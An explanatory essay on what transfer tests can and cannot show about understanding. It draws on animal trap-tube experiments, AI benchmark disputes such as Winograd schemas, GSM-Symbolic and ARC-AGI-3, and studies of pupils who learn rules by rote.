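A question can be new without being out-of-distribution. If a pupil has practised on random two-digit sums, 47 + 36 may be new to the pupil, but it comes from the same source as the practice sums. Three-digit sums are out-of-distribution because that source never produces them. A test consisting only of two-digit sums with carrying is also out-of-distribution. Any of those sums could have appeared in practice, but they are much more common in the test. Strictly, the term describes a source of questions, not a single question. It is also relative to the learner, since different pupils have practised on different questions.

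Testers can make the new question Q differ from the original problem P in at least five ways, and each rules out a different rival explanation of a pupil's right answers. Suppose P is "A cyclist rides at 12 km/h for 3 hours. How long is the ride in kilometres?", to which the answer is 36.

| Change | New question | Right answer | Rival explanation, with its answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same problem reworded | A cyclist set off 3 hours ago and has kept up a steady 12 km/h. How many kilometres is that? | 36 | Remembering the exact text: no answer |
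| Irrelevant detail added | A cyclist on a 10 kg bicycle rides at 12 km/h for 3 hours. How long is the ride? | 36 | Multiplying all the numbers: 360 |
| Larger instance | On a long tour, a cyclist rides at 12 km/h for 128 hours in total. How long is the tour? | 1,536 | Remembering products up to 12 × 12: no answer |
| One assumption changed | A cyclist is out for 3 hours but rests for 1 of them, and otherwise rides at 12 km/h. How long is the ride? | 24 | Multiplying the speed by the total time, whatever happens: 36 |
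| Principle moved to a new subject | A tap delivers 12 litres a minute. How many litres does it deliver in 5 minutes? | 60 | Multiplying only in questions about travel: no answer |

The reworded question rules out very little, because a pupil who remembers that the cyclist problem with a 12 and a 3 has the answer 36 will still get it right. A careful teacher would change the numbers too. The bicycle question and the rest question work best as a pair, because a pupil who has learned to ignore any extra number will get the first right but wrongly answer 36 to the second.

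Different things can also explain a failure. A pupil who multiplies 12 by 128 incorrectly may understand speed but have made a slip in a long calculation. One who can't do the tap problem may understand cycling but not have noticed that a flow of water works the same way, which arguably has to be learned separately.

### Clever Hans and the trap-tube

Animals can't explain their answers, so research on them relies heavily on transfer tests. In the early 1900s a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with a hoof. A committee looked for trickery and found none. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they didn't know the answers to. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the answer, but now he nearly always failed, which he would not have done if he could add. Pfungst discovered that questioners leaned forward a little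 to watch the hoof and unintentionally straightened up when it reached the right number, and that Hans stopped tapping when they moved.

The rival explanation is often harder to identify, as a long series of trap-tube experiments shows. Food lies in a clear horizontal tube, to one side of a hole in the middle, with a small container, the trap, below the hole. The animal has to push the food out with a stick. Pushing from the end farther from the food moves it away from the trap and out of the tube, while pushing from the nearer end makes it fall into the trap.

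In *Lack of comprehension of cause-effect relations in tool-using capuchin monkeys (Cebus apella)*, Visalberghi and Limongelli (1994) gave this task to four capuchins that could already push food out of a plain tube. Each monkey had 140 trials. Three stayed at chance, but the fourth, Rb, succeeded on 95% of its last 60 trials.

With the trap in the middle, however, the correct end is always the one farther from the food, so Rb could have succeeded by comparing distances without considering the trap. The researchers therefore tested Rb on a tube with the trap off centre, where the far end can be the wrong one. Rb kept using the far end and succeeded on only 20% of trials. Guessing would have given 50%, so Rb was still applying the old rule and was not simply confused by the new tube.

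Chimpanzees did better. In *Comprehension of cause-effect relations in a tool-using task by chimpanzees*, Limongelli, Boysen and Visalberghi (1995) report that two out of five succeeded well above chance. With the trap off centre, one made a single mistake and the other made three in 30 trials. The researchers concluded that these two were not using the distance rule and probably understood how their pushing affected the food.

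But the first chimpanzee's only mistake came on its first attempt, when it pushed from the far end, as the distance rule predicts. Both animals may have started with that rule and dropped it after losing food once or twice. When an animal is rewarded for right answers, it can learn during the test, so its first trial is the best evidence of what it already knew.

### The harmless trap

Visalberghi and Limongelli also turned the tube upside down, which put the trap above the food, where it could catch nothing. Other researchers adopted this as a standard control, reasoning that an animal that understood traps would stop avoiding a harmless one. Rb kept avoiding it, and so did Megan, the only one of four chimpanzees in Daniel Povinelli's laboratory to master the ordinary tube. Megan still pushed from the far end on 39 of 40 trials, and Povinelli and a colleague concluded that she did not understand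 how the trap worked.

The inverted tube is a poor transfer test because food comes out whichever end the animal uses, whether it understands the trap or follows a shortcut. Seed, Hanus and Call (2011), in *Causal Knowledge in Corvids, Primates, and Children*, point out that an animal loses nothing by keeping its old habit. An animal that drops the habit may still not understand traps, since it may have relied on some visual detail that the inverted tube lacks.

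In 2005 Silva, Page and Silva gave the problem to adult humans. Ten students pushed sweets out of plastic tubes, some with working traps and some with inverted ones. They avoided the working trap on all 50 trials where they could. But when the trap was inverted and the sweet lay nearer one end, they pushed from the end farther from the sweet on 36 of 40 trials, much as Megan had done. They did the same on 16 of 20 trials with no trap, and showed no preference when the sweet lay in the middle of a tube with an inverted trap. They seem to have wanted to move the sweet the shorter distance.

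Another of their experiments used drawings of the trap-table, where the subject pulls one of two rakes to drag food across a surface. One side of the table had a hole, but not in the food's path. Povinelli had assumed that anyone who understood holes would have no preference between the rakes. Of 19 students, 15 avoided the hole in one drawing and 16 in another, and most explained that the side without a hole was safer. By the standard Povinelli applied to Megan, most of these students would count as not understanding that things fall into holes.

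Testers should therefore try a transfer test on people who already have the relevant understanding before using the test to conclude that others lack it. For the trap-tube test, this check needed only a few students and some plastic tubing, but it came eleven years after the first trap-tube paper. The potemkin experiments on language models did not include this check, because no group of people did the tasks. The check is only a minimum, because others may still be able to use a shortcut to pass a test that competent adults pass.

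### Making the old habit costly

*Investigating Physical Cognition in Rooks Corvus frugilegus* (2006) describes a better design. Rooks belong to the crow family and don't normally use tools in the wild, so the researchers put the stick in the tube for them. The tube had two traps, only one of which could trap food. Its bottom was sealed with a black disc, so any food that fell in stayed there. In one version, the other trap had a disc across its top, and the food slid over it. In another version, that trap had no disc, so the food dropped through and the bird could reach it.

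Seven of eight rooks learned to avoid the working trap in 30 to 140 trials, and they coped immediately when the researchers switched between the two versions. But they could have done this by avoiding any trap with a disc at the bottom.

The researchers then removed the working trap and put the two harmless ones in the same tube. In one test they plugged the ends, so the food could come out only through the open trap and the bird had to pull it away from the disc. In the other they lowered the tube onto a shelf, which blocked the open trap, so the bird had to pull the food towards the disc. The disc looked the same in both tests, but the correct direction was reversed. Six of the seven rooks performed at chance, and one female solved both tests. Each test had 20 trials, and a bird choosing at random would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so she is unlikely to have solved both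 by luck.

Eight chimpanzees later worked on a similar problem, moving the food with their fingers through holes in the front of a box. All eight learned to avoid a trap, after 66 trials on average, but again only one passed both final tests.

Seed and colleagues also describe a reverse test that keeps the visible cue but removes the cause. Twelve apes chose between two strings tied to food, one with a visible gap, and eight learned to pull the unbroken string. In another version, a lid hid the middle of the real strings, and the researchers stuck a broken and an unbroken string on top in matching positions. The gap was just as reliable a guide as before, but none of the apes learned to use it in 100 trials.

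An ape that had only learned to avoid the side with the gap should have managed both versions. Children behaved similarly with a trap box. All eight three-and-a-half-year-olds solved a transparent box, but none of the children that age could use stickers that marked the traps on a covered box. But the stickers may have been hard because a child has to treat them as symbols.

### When the format causes the failure

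A test-taker who fails a transfer test may have trouble with the new format rather than the principle. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *How great apes perform on a modified trap-tube task*, let ten apes either push the food away or rake it towards themselves, and nearly all preferred to rake. Three of them avoided the trap when it worked and stopped avoiding it when it was inverted. The same three failed the original task, which allowed only pushing.

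The trap-table, which normally has two rakes already in position, has a similar problem. For *Task constraints mask great apes' ability to solve the trap-table task*, Girndt, Meier and Call (2008) tested 37 apes, including 20 chimpanzees. The chimpanzees performed at chance in their first ten trials with the standard arrangement, but 80% of them chose the correct side on the first trial when they had a single rake to place themselves.

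Tools may also take up attention that an ape needs for the trap. In *The cognitive underpinnings of flexible tool use in great apes*, apes that guided food through a maze with their fingers did better than apes that used a tool. Horner and Whiten (2007), in *Learning from other's mistakes?*, found that three- and four-year-old children also struggled with the trap-tube, although children of about that age solved the transparent box with their fingers.

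A tester can guard against this by changing as little as possible. Martin-Ordas and Call (2009), in *Assessing Generalization Within and Between Trap Tasks in the Great Apes*, gave eight apes a trap that looked exactly like the working one but had no hole leading into it. Four used the presence of the hole to decide what to do. The other four may have had the same harmless preferences as Silva's students, so their results are harder to interpret. A tester can also add a control in the new format for which the principle and the shortcut give the same answer. If a pupil fails that too, the teacher should suspect that the format caused the failure.

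### Who decides what is unfamiliar

Povinelli and Henley (2020) raise a more basic objection in *More Rope Tricks Reveal Why More Task Variants Will Never Lead to…*. They draped a rope around a peg on a block that carried food. Pulling just one end dragged the rope off the peg, so a chimpanzee had to pull both ends at once to get the food. By the fourth trial, five of seven chimpanzees were taking both ends or correcting themselves in time.

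Povinelli's early work relied on transfer tests, but he and Henley now argue that no result of this experiment, not even perfect performance from the first trial, could have shown that the apes grasped an idea such as force. A task must be familiar enough for the animal to make sense of it, but unfamiliar enough that past experience can't provide the solution. No theory specifies how unfamiliar that is, and these apes had nearly twenty years of experience with ropes, rakes and similar objects. Povinelli and Henley add that any animal capable of abstract reasoning must also be able to reason about what it perceives, and that this simpler ability would always be enough to explain its success.

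The argument is strong against the claim that passing a test proves a grasp of force or gravity. It is much weaker against a test of a particular rival rule, because the rival determines which differences matter. Moving the trap off centre would change the distance rule's answer, but painting the tube red would not. A tester who compares two rules in this way doesn't need a general measure of unfamiliarity. If the simpler ability can explain every possible result, no experiment counts against it, but it also doesn't predict which apes will succeed on the next task.

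Unfamiliarity matters more when the rival explanation is memory of the question itself. Outsiders can rarely search a language model's training data, so they can't say what is new to it. Testers can respond in several ways:

- They can change one assumption in a well-known problem, so that the remembered answer is wrong. The cyclist's rest does this, provided that the altered version isn't in the training data too.
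- They can generate questions at random from a set too large for anyone to store, like Levesque's lists of twenty ten-digit numbers.
- They can train a learner on material that they control, as Othello-GPT's developers did when they left out a quarter of the game tree.

These methods can make it unlikely that a learner answered correctly by remembering a particular question. They are less good at showing that the kind of question was new to the learner, unless the testers control everything the learner has seen.

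Publishing a transfer test weakens it, because later test-takers can practise on it. Once textbooks include problems about cyclists who stop for a rest, pupils can learn "subtract the rest time, then multiply" as one more pattern. Examiners can keep their questions private and write new ones for each sitting, but pupils can still practise that type of question.

But practice doesn't always produce another shortcut. The chimpanzees that had worked on the trap box later faced a trap task that differed in size, shape, colour and material. They solved it quickly, while all but one of the inexperienced chimpanzees failed to solve it within 150 trials. Seed and colleagues infer that the experienced animals had learned something about how traps work, such as whether a surface is continuous. Similarly, practice on a published test makes a pass weaker evidence of understanding, but it doesn't show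 that the learner lacks understanding.

### What a pass excludes

A transfer test is also a finite set of questions, so many different rules would produce the same right answers. A tester can estimate the error rate by asking many randomly chosen questions of the new kind, but the estimate applies only to that kind. Passing the test does exclude the rules that would have failed it.

*Folk Physics for Crows?* (Taylor, 2020) reviews experiments in which three of six New Caledonian crows, a species that makes hooked tools in the wild, learned to pull food out of a trap-tube. The hole in the first tube had a blue rim, and the crows still succeeded when the researchers removed the rim, so they weren't relying on its colour. They passed the inverted-tube control. They also solved the trap-table, which looks very different from a tube but has the same causal structure, so their rule was not tied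 to the tube's appearance.

The same crows then failed a test using a tube with two holes, only one of which had a base that would trap the food. Taylor takes this as a sign that they had learned not to pull food into a hole but had not worked out that gravity was the reason. Taylor also thinks it is too early to say that crows can't reason about such causes, since animals' results vary so much with the format of the test. However, the rule "avoid holes" had given the right answer in every earlier test. If the researchers had stopped at the trap-table, they would have ruled out the blue rim and the look of the tube as explanations for the crows' success, but they would have had no evidence that the crows weren't just avoiding holes.

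## What changed and unseen questions have shown about AI models

AI researchers have also had to replace one transfer test with another, because each test excluded only the shortcuts its designers had thought of. The best-documented case is a set of questions about pronouns. Within a decade, language models could answer them about as well as people.

### Winograd schemas

In 2012 Hector Levesque, whose book of sums appeared earlier in this report, proposed the Winograd schema challenge with Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern. They wanted a more objective test than Turing's, one that didn't depend on fooling a human judge. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* gives the history up to 2021.

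A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, each followed by a question about a pronoun. In one pair, someone poured water from a bottle into a cup "until it was full" or "until it was empty". "It" means the cup in the first sentence and the bottle in the second, so a program that always chooses the cup will get one of the two right. Since the sentences share all their other words, simple statistics about which words occur together shouldn't help much. The inventors wrote a few hundred schemas that they believed were "Google-proof", meaning a program couldn't find the answers with a web search.

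The test seemed to work at first, when the winner of a 2016 competition got 58% of the sentences right and guessing would have scored about 50%. But in 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3 got nearly 90% right, and by 2021 other models had reached about 97% on one popular set of these sentences, roughly the same as people.

Many of the schemas in the popular set turned out not to be Google-proof. One example is "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", paired with the same sentence ending in "slower". Models learn from ordinary text to associate sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness. A model could use that association to identify what "it" refers to in both sentences, without working out what happens when one vehicle passes another.

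In 2019 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI tried to repair the test with WinoGrande, a collection of 44,000 sentences. They paid online workers to write the sentences in pairs, ran a fairly simple AI method on each sentence and threw out the ones it solved too easily. Models that had matched people on the original schemas scored much lower on WinoGrande. Within two years, the best of a larger generation of models, which had also trained on thousands of WinoGrande examples, got close to 90% right, compared with about 94% for people.

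A weak filter can't remove every pattern that a stronger model might use. The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that a model used it, but a follow-up study provided better evidence. The filter had assessed sentences individually, so it had removed only one sentence from some pairs. The follow-up used only complete pairs and required both answers to be right, and under this scoring models did much worse than people. The stricter scoring exposes a fixed preference for one noun, but it would still miss the sports-car association.

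In her Quanta Magazine article, Melanie Mitchell concluded that models often reach high scores through statistical shortcuts. She also argued that a machine exposed only to language couldn't understand it, because understanding language requires understanding the world. Her first conclusion follows from the experiments, but her second goes well beyond them, since a model that fails some pairs may just need more or better text. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), Davis, Morgenstern, Vid Kocijan and others took a similar view of the scores, accepting that models had beaten the test but not that this showed common sense.

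The challenge also rested on the assumption that a model able to work out the trickiest pronouns could manage the ordinary ones in a newspaper. Porada (2025), in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding*, examined this with models such as Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024. The models did well on Winograd-style questions but relatively poorly on some pronouns in everyday text, where older programs built for the task could beat them. A person who could answer the hard questions would probably have managed the easy ones too.

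### Two disputed papers from Apple

In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, into templates with changeable names and numbers. In one version they added details that didn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are slightly smaller than average. Some models subtracted those five from the total. Adding such details lowered scores by up to 65%.

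Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in *Towards More Rigorous Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) that many of the smaller drops, where only names and numbers changed, could be due to chance. The templates also tended to produce larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder. Neither point explains the drops caused by adding an irrelevant detail, as in the kiwi problem. But on problems of that kind, the strongest model in the original study, OpenAI's o1-preview, lost only about 17%, and the best models of late 2026 correctly answer 96% to 98% of the elementary questions in a test, described below, that was designed to trick them.

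*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, used puzzles that could grow without changing their rules. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves

Reasoning models solved the small versions, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to zero, even when the prompt included a correct method.

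Alex Lawsen objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) that some of the tasks were impossible. The fifteen-disk puzzle takes 32,767 moves, each written as three numbers, so the answer alone would exceed the models' limit of 64,000 tokens. The larger versions of another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would print the moves for fifteen disks, they could write one.

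Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), and their results partly support each side. When the researchers used only solvable versions of the river crossing puzzle, models easily solved ones with more than a hundred pairs. But the models still failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, which takes only 255 moves, so the length limit doesn't fully explain their failures.

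Later that year, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that they had solved the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi with no errors in its 1,048,575 moves. They used a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, but asked it for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several answers.

### One rule at many lengths

Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, combine puzzles of increasing size with paired sentences. They take the distinction between competence and performance from Chomsky, and argue that a claim about competence covers every problem governed by the same rule, whatever its length or wording. Since nobody can test all of these problems, Jiang and Zhai look for failures.

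The rule concerns people standing in a line. The model reads a shuffled list of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", one for each pair of neighbours, and must say whether the person at one end of the line is in front of the person at the other. Each problem comes in two versions. The second rewords some of the statements, so that "Amy is in front of Bob" becomes "Bob is behind Amy", and shuffles the list again, which leaves the correct answer unchanged. The lines ranged from 4 to 1,024 people, with 200 pairs of problems at each length.

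Every pair has one of three outcomes. The model gets both versions right (R), exactly one right (U) or neither (D). These shares add up to 1, and the model's average accuracy is

R + U/2

With 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original versions right, but it got both versions right in only 56.8% of pairs. It got exactly one right in another 32.7%, so its average over the two versions was about 73%. With four people, it got both right in 97% of pairs. Someone tossing a coin would average 50% and get both right in 25% of pairs.

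A model can get nearly the same total score on two wordings of a test while answering many of the individual questions inconsistently. Across all lengths, GPT-5-mini scored 70% on the original wording and 72% on the other, but in about a third of the pairs it got one version right and the other wrong. A tester who saw only the totals would miss this, because the changes in each direction nearly cancelled out.

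Jiang and Zhai then tested the two changes separately. Shuffling the statements again, without turning any round, changed the GPT models' accuracy by at most 1.4 percentage points. Turning every statement round lowered GPT-4.1's accuracy by a further 9.1 points and GPT-5's by a further 11.2. The choice between "in front of" and "behind" therefore affected these models much more than the order of the statements.

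Other changes of vocabulary had larger effects. When "left" and "right" replaced "in front of" and "behind", GPT-4.1's accuracy on the original version fell from 93.1% to 70.9%, averaged over all lengths. It answered "yes" to 78% of these questions, although "yes" was correct for only half. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B improved from 81.4% to 86.2% with the same substitution. With invented words for directions, no model's pairs of answers agreed much more often than they would under biased guessing, even though the prompt explained how to reverse each direction.

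Most of these results come from models answering without extended reasoning. With its reasoning set to "high", GPT-5.4 scored 99.9% on the original version and 99.4% on the reworded one, across all lengths up to 1,024. In a separate test with problems involving 2,048 people, it got 94% of the original versions right but only 65% of the reworded ones. Jiang and Zhai also changed how they presented the problems in that test, so the extra length may not have caused the failures.

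Because the question always asks about the two ends of the line, the model can ignore nearly all the statements. If Amy is at one end, only one statement mentions her, and if it places her in front of Bob, she must be at the front. A right answer therefore doesn't show that the model followed the whole chain. This shortcut ought to work equally well at any length, so failures on long lists may come from trouble finding the relevant sentence or interpreting "behind", and can't show how many steps of inference a model can manage.

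Jiang and Zhai also tested what a model learns from practice. They trained a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples that used other relations, such as comparisons, and left out "in front of" and "behind". It reached 100% on the relations it had practised but stayed at around 55% on the missing pair. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for right answers and for giving consistent answers across wordings, transferred much better and raised its accuracy on the original version from 55.6% to 81.2%. But on lines of 256 people or more, its answers to the two versions still agreed no more often than biased guessing would predict. The model seems to have learned particular words from the worked examples and something more general, but still limited, from reinforcement learning.

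### Easy questions asked more than once

Google researchers have tested stronger models for consistency on much simpler questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that most people can answer. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The prompts come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations.

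The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variations, they averaged 85.8%. GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The weakest of the models compared in detail scored 18.6%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with its mistakes scattered at random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89). The stricter figure therefore measures how much the occasional mistakes matter to someone who needs every answer to be right, and isn't evidence of a second defect.

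The top five models got every family right at least once in four attempts. None of them had a kind of question that it always failed, the way a person who never carries digits always fails sums that need carrying. This is the most useful result for a tester who suspects a misunderstanding. But four attempts is a lenient standard, because someone who guesses on a yes-or-no question will be right at least once about 94% of the time.

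Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they favoured failures that would look absurd. A random sample of equally simple questions would therefore probably produce fewer mistakes. About 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text and symbols. Misreading a neon sign is a real mistake, but it is weak evidence that a model doesn't understand colours or letters.

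### Games without instructions

The ARC puzzles come closer to a test of unfamiliar principles. François Chollet designed them to require very little beyond what small children know, such as that objects hold together. In ARC-AGI-1, the set of coloured grids that Beger and colleagues used, the solver sees worked examples. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, puts the player in a simple two-dimensional game without stating the rules or the goal. The player has to try things out, guess what the game is about and plan a way through each level. The main test uses games that are not public, and scores depend on how few actions the player needs compared with people.

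Models initially scored close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, depending on how the software around the model handled its earlier reasoning. The standard set-up carries forward only the notes the model saves. The other set-up preserves the model's reasoning from one move to the next and summarises it when it gets too long.

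Several models now have both scores, as Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported in December.

| Model | Standard set-up | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The harness, the software surrounding GPT-6 Astra, explains the difference between the model's two scores. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits the harness with the whole of the higher score, which is misleading. The harness preserved the model's own reasoning and didn't contain the rules of the games. GPT-6 Astra had to discover those by playing, and it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. It also wrote down what it learned in a compact notation of its own, with logical rules for how each game worked.

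A model that succeeds at a private game with no instructions is very unlikely to be recalling the answer. The game may still be familiar in other ways, because ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games and developers can build more like them for training. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the result impressive but said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected the model to do best where answers can be verified and to struggle with open-ended real-world work.

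### Problems that nobody had solved

Unsolved mathematical problems test a model on questions whose answers no examiner has written down. Even a private test's answers could leak into training data, but a model can't have seen a complete solution if none exists. Its questioners also can't give the answer away unintentionally, as Clever Hans's did, because they don't know it.

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic and Harvard, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when certain functions built from polynomials can be reversed. Several independent mathematicians verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

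On 20 November Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859, and it says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If it is true, the prime numbers stay much closer to their predicted distribution than mathematicians could otherwise guarantee. In August Claude had already raised the share of these zeros proven to lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic said that the August result drew on decades of human research, and didn't expect the techniques to lead to a full proof.

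The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) describes how mathematicians and programmers confirmed the proof within a day. Experts had already examined the formal statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved that exact statement, and several separate checkers accepted every step.

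Luck, remembered answers or a rule that works only on easy cases can't explain a result like this, because one wrong step would have made the checkers reject the proof. But the model may have combined already published methods, as it did in August. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) also reports that Alpöge steered the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore evidence about a mathematician and a model working together, and it doesn't settle how far Claude would have got alone.

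A proof also doesn't show how often the model fails. A search can discard thousands of bad ideas as long as something reliably identifies the good one, and people hear about the problems that were solved, not every problem that somebody tried. The Riemann proof shows the best that Claude and Alpöge could do, while Humanity's First Exam measures how often models make mistakes on simple questions. A model can help prove a great theorem and still make such mistakes, just as a great mathematician can sometimes misread a sign.

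Finding a proof is also a different ability from explaining one. In August, Claude helped write a paper of nearly 100 pages on the six-sphere, a six-dimensional version of the surface of a ball. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the paper was very poorly written. Mathematicians usually expect someone who understands a proof to be able to explain its main idea. By that standard, the models have so far given less evidence of understanding than their results alone might suggest.

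Open-ended work, where Marcus expects models to struggle, is harder to test. Researchers could ask a model to invent a new way of training neural networks, and compare its method with a good one that people have only just found. The model couldn't remember a method it had never seen. But with nothing like Lean to confirm its ideas, it would need slow and expensive experiments whose results are partly noise. If its method fell far short of the human one, the model might be poor at having ideas, or only at telling which ones work. If its method was as good, the researchers would need to be sure that the training data contained no description of the human one.

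### What a failure shows

A model can fail a test without lacking the ability being tested, like the apes that avoided the trap only when they could rake the food. In *Anthropocentric Bias and the Possibility of Artificial Cognition* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue that testers often assume that whatever wouldn't hinder a person wouldn't hinder a model either.

The format of a question is one such hindrance. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) compared two ways of testing whether a language model can tell good grammar from bad. One was to ask the model which of two sentences was better, and the other was to check which sentence it gave the higher probability. The direct question often gave worse results, although it tested the same knowledge. Answering questions about sentences takes an extra skill, so a model that fails may lack only that skill.

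Models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, which can also hide an ability, such as counting letters in "strawberry". A tester can check this by putting spaces between the letters, so that the model receives them more or less one by one. If it then counts correctly, the chunks caused the earlier mistake.

Length limits are easy to overlook because the model just stops. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B up to 24,000 tokens to reason about problems involving people in a line. Among the answers it finished, it got 100% of the original versions and 99.6% of the reworded ones right. Counting unfinished answers as wrong lowered these scores to 87% and 79%. The higher scores may slightly overstate the model's ability, because the problems it didn't finish were probably harder, but the lower scores clearly reflect the token limit as well as the model's reasoning.

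OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the benchmark's official software deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The software also deleted the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used summaries instead of deleting old moves, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. A person who forgot every plan right after acting on it would also play badly, even if they could reason well.

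OpenAI had an obvious interest in the higher score, and testing each company's models with different settings makes them harder to compare. The Decoder quoted Chollet as accepting some loss of comparability "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

Excuses of this kind need evidence as well. If one is correct, the model should succeed once the tester removes the hindrance. For example, a length limit can't explain GPT-5.4's mistakes with 2,048 people, because none of its answers were cut off. Something in the length or presentation of those problems still caused it to fail.

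The tester also has to remove the hindrance without doing part of the task. OpenAI's settings contained no information about the games, so GPT-5.6 Sol's improvement came from an ability it already had. For the twenty-disk Tower of Hanoi, however, Meyerson and colleagues split the puzzle into single moves and told the model which strategy to follow. The million correct moves therefore show that the model could apply a plan reliably with the help of votes, but not that it could have come up with one.

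## People who give right answers by rote

People, too, can carry out plans they couldn't have come up with. Pupils learn that to divide by a fraction you turn it upside down and multiply, and they can use this rule correctly for years without knowing why it works. Skemp (1976), in *Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding*, calls this instrumental understanding, or "rules without reasons". He contrasts it with relational understanding, which is knowing both what to do and why.

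Skemp, a British specialist in mathematics education, had not previously counted instrumental understanding as understanding at all, but it is what many pupils and teachers mean by the word. A child who is told that the area of a rectangle is its length times its breadth says "Oh, I see", does the exercise and offers a page of right answers as proof of understanding.

One boy whom Skemp helped had learned to multiply decimals by dropping the points, multiplying the whole numbers and putting a point back, so that the answer had as many decimal places as the two numbers had between them. For 4.8 × 0.6 this gives 48 × 6 = 288, then 2.88, which is right. The boy used the same method for 4.8 ÷ 0.6. He worked out 48 ÷ 6 = 8, gave it two decimal places and wrote 0.08. The right answer is 8, as the reasons behind the rule show:

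4.8 × 0.6 = (48 ÷ 10) × (6 ÷ 10) = 288 ÷ 100 = 2.88
4.8 ÷ 0.6 = (48 ÷ 10) ÷ (6 ÷ 10) = 48 ÷ 6 = 8

The two tens make a hundred when you multiply, which moves the point two places, but they cancel when you divide. A pupil who knew this would not apply the multiplication rule to division, but would get the same marks as Skemp's pupil on a page of multiplications.

Skemp compares the two kinds of understanding to two ways of knowing a town. One visitor has memorised a few routes, while another has a mental map. Both can walk to the office, and someone watching can't tell them apart until one takes a wrong turn or has to go somewhere new. Skemp also admits that rules are often quicker and more reliable than reasons, and that mathematicians use them too. So a person who works by rule on one occasion may still know the reasons.

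### Benny

*Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (Erlwanger, 1973) describes how a twelve-year-old named Benny explained the way he got his answers. His teacher considered him one of her best mathematics pupils, and he was in the small group that had completed the most units in the class. Since second grade he had used Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), an American course in which children worked alone through printed exercises and took frequent tests. An aide marked the answers against a key, and the pass mark was 80%.

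Benny converted fractions to decimals by adding the top and bottom numbers and then placing a point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. This method makes 4/11 and 11/4 both 1.5, which didn't trouble him. To add .3 and .4, he added the digits and gave the answer two decimal places because the problem contained two, which made .07. Skemp's pupil misapplied the same rule to division. The rule works for multiplication, so Benny correctly got 3.2 for 8 × .4 and .024 for .2 × .3 × .4.

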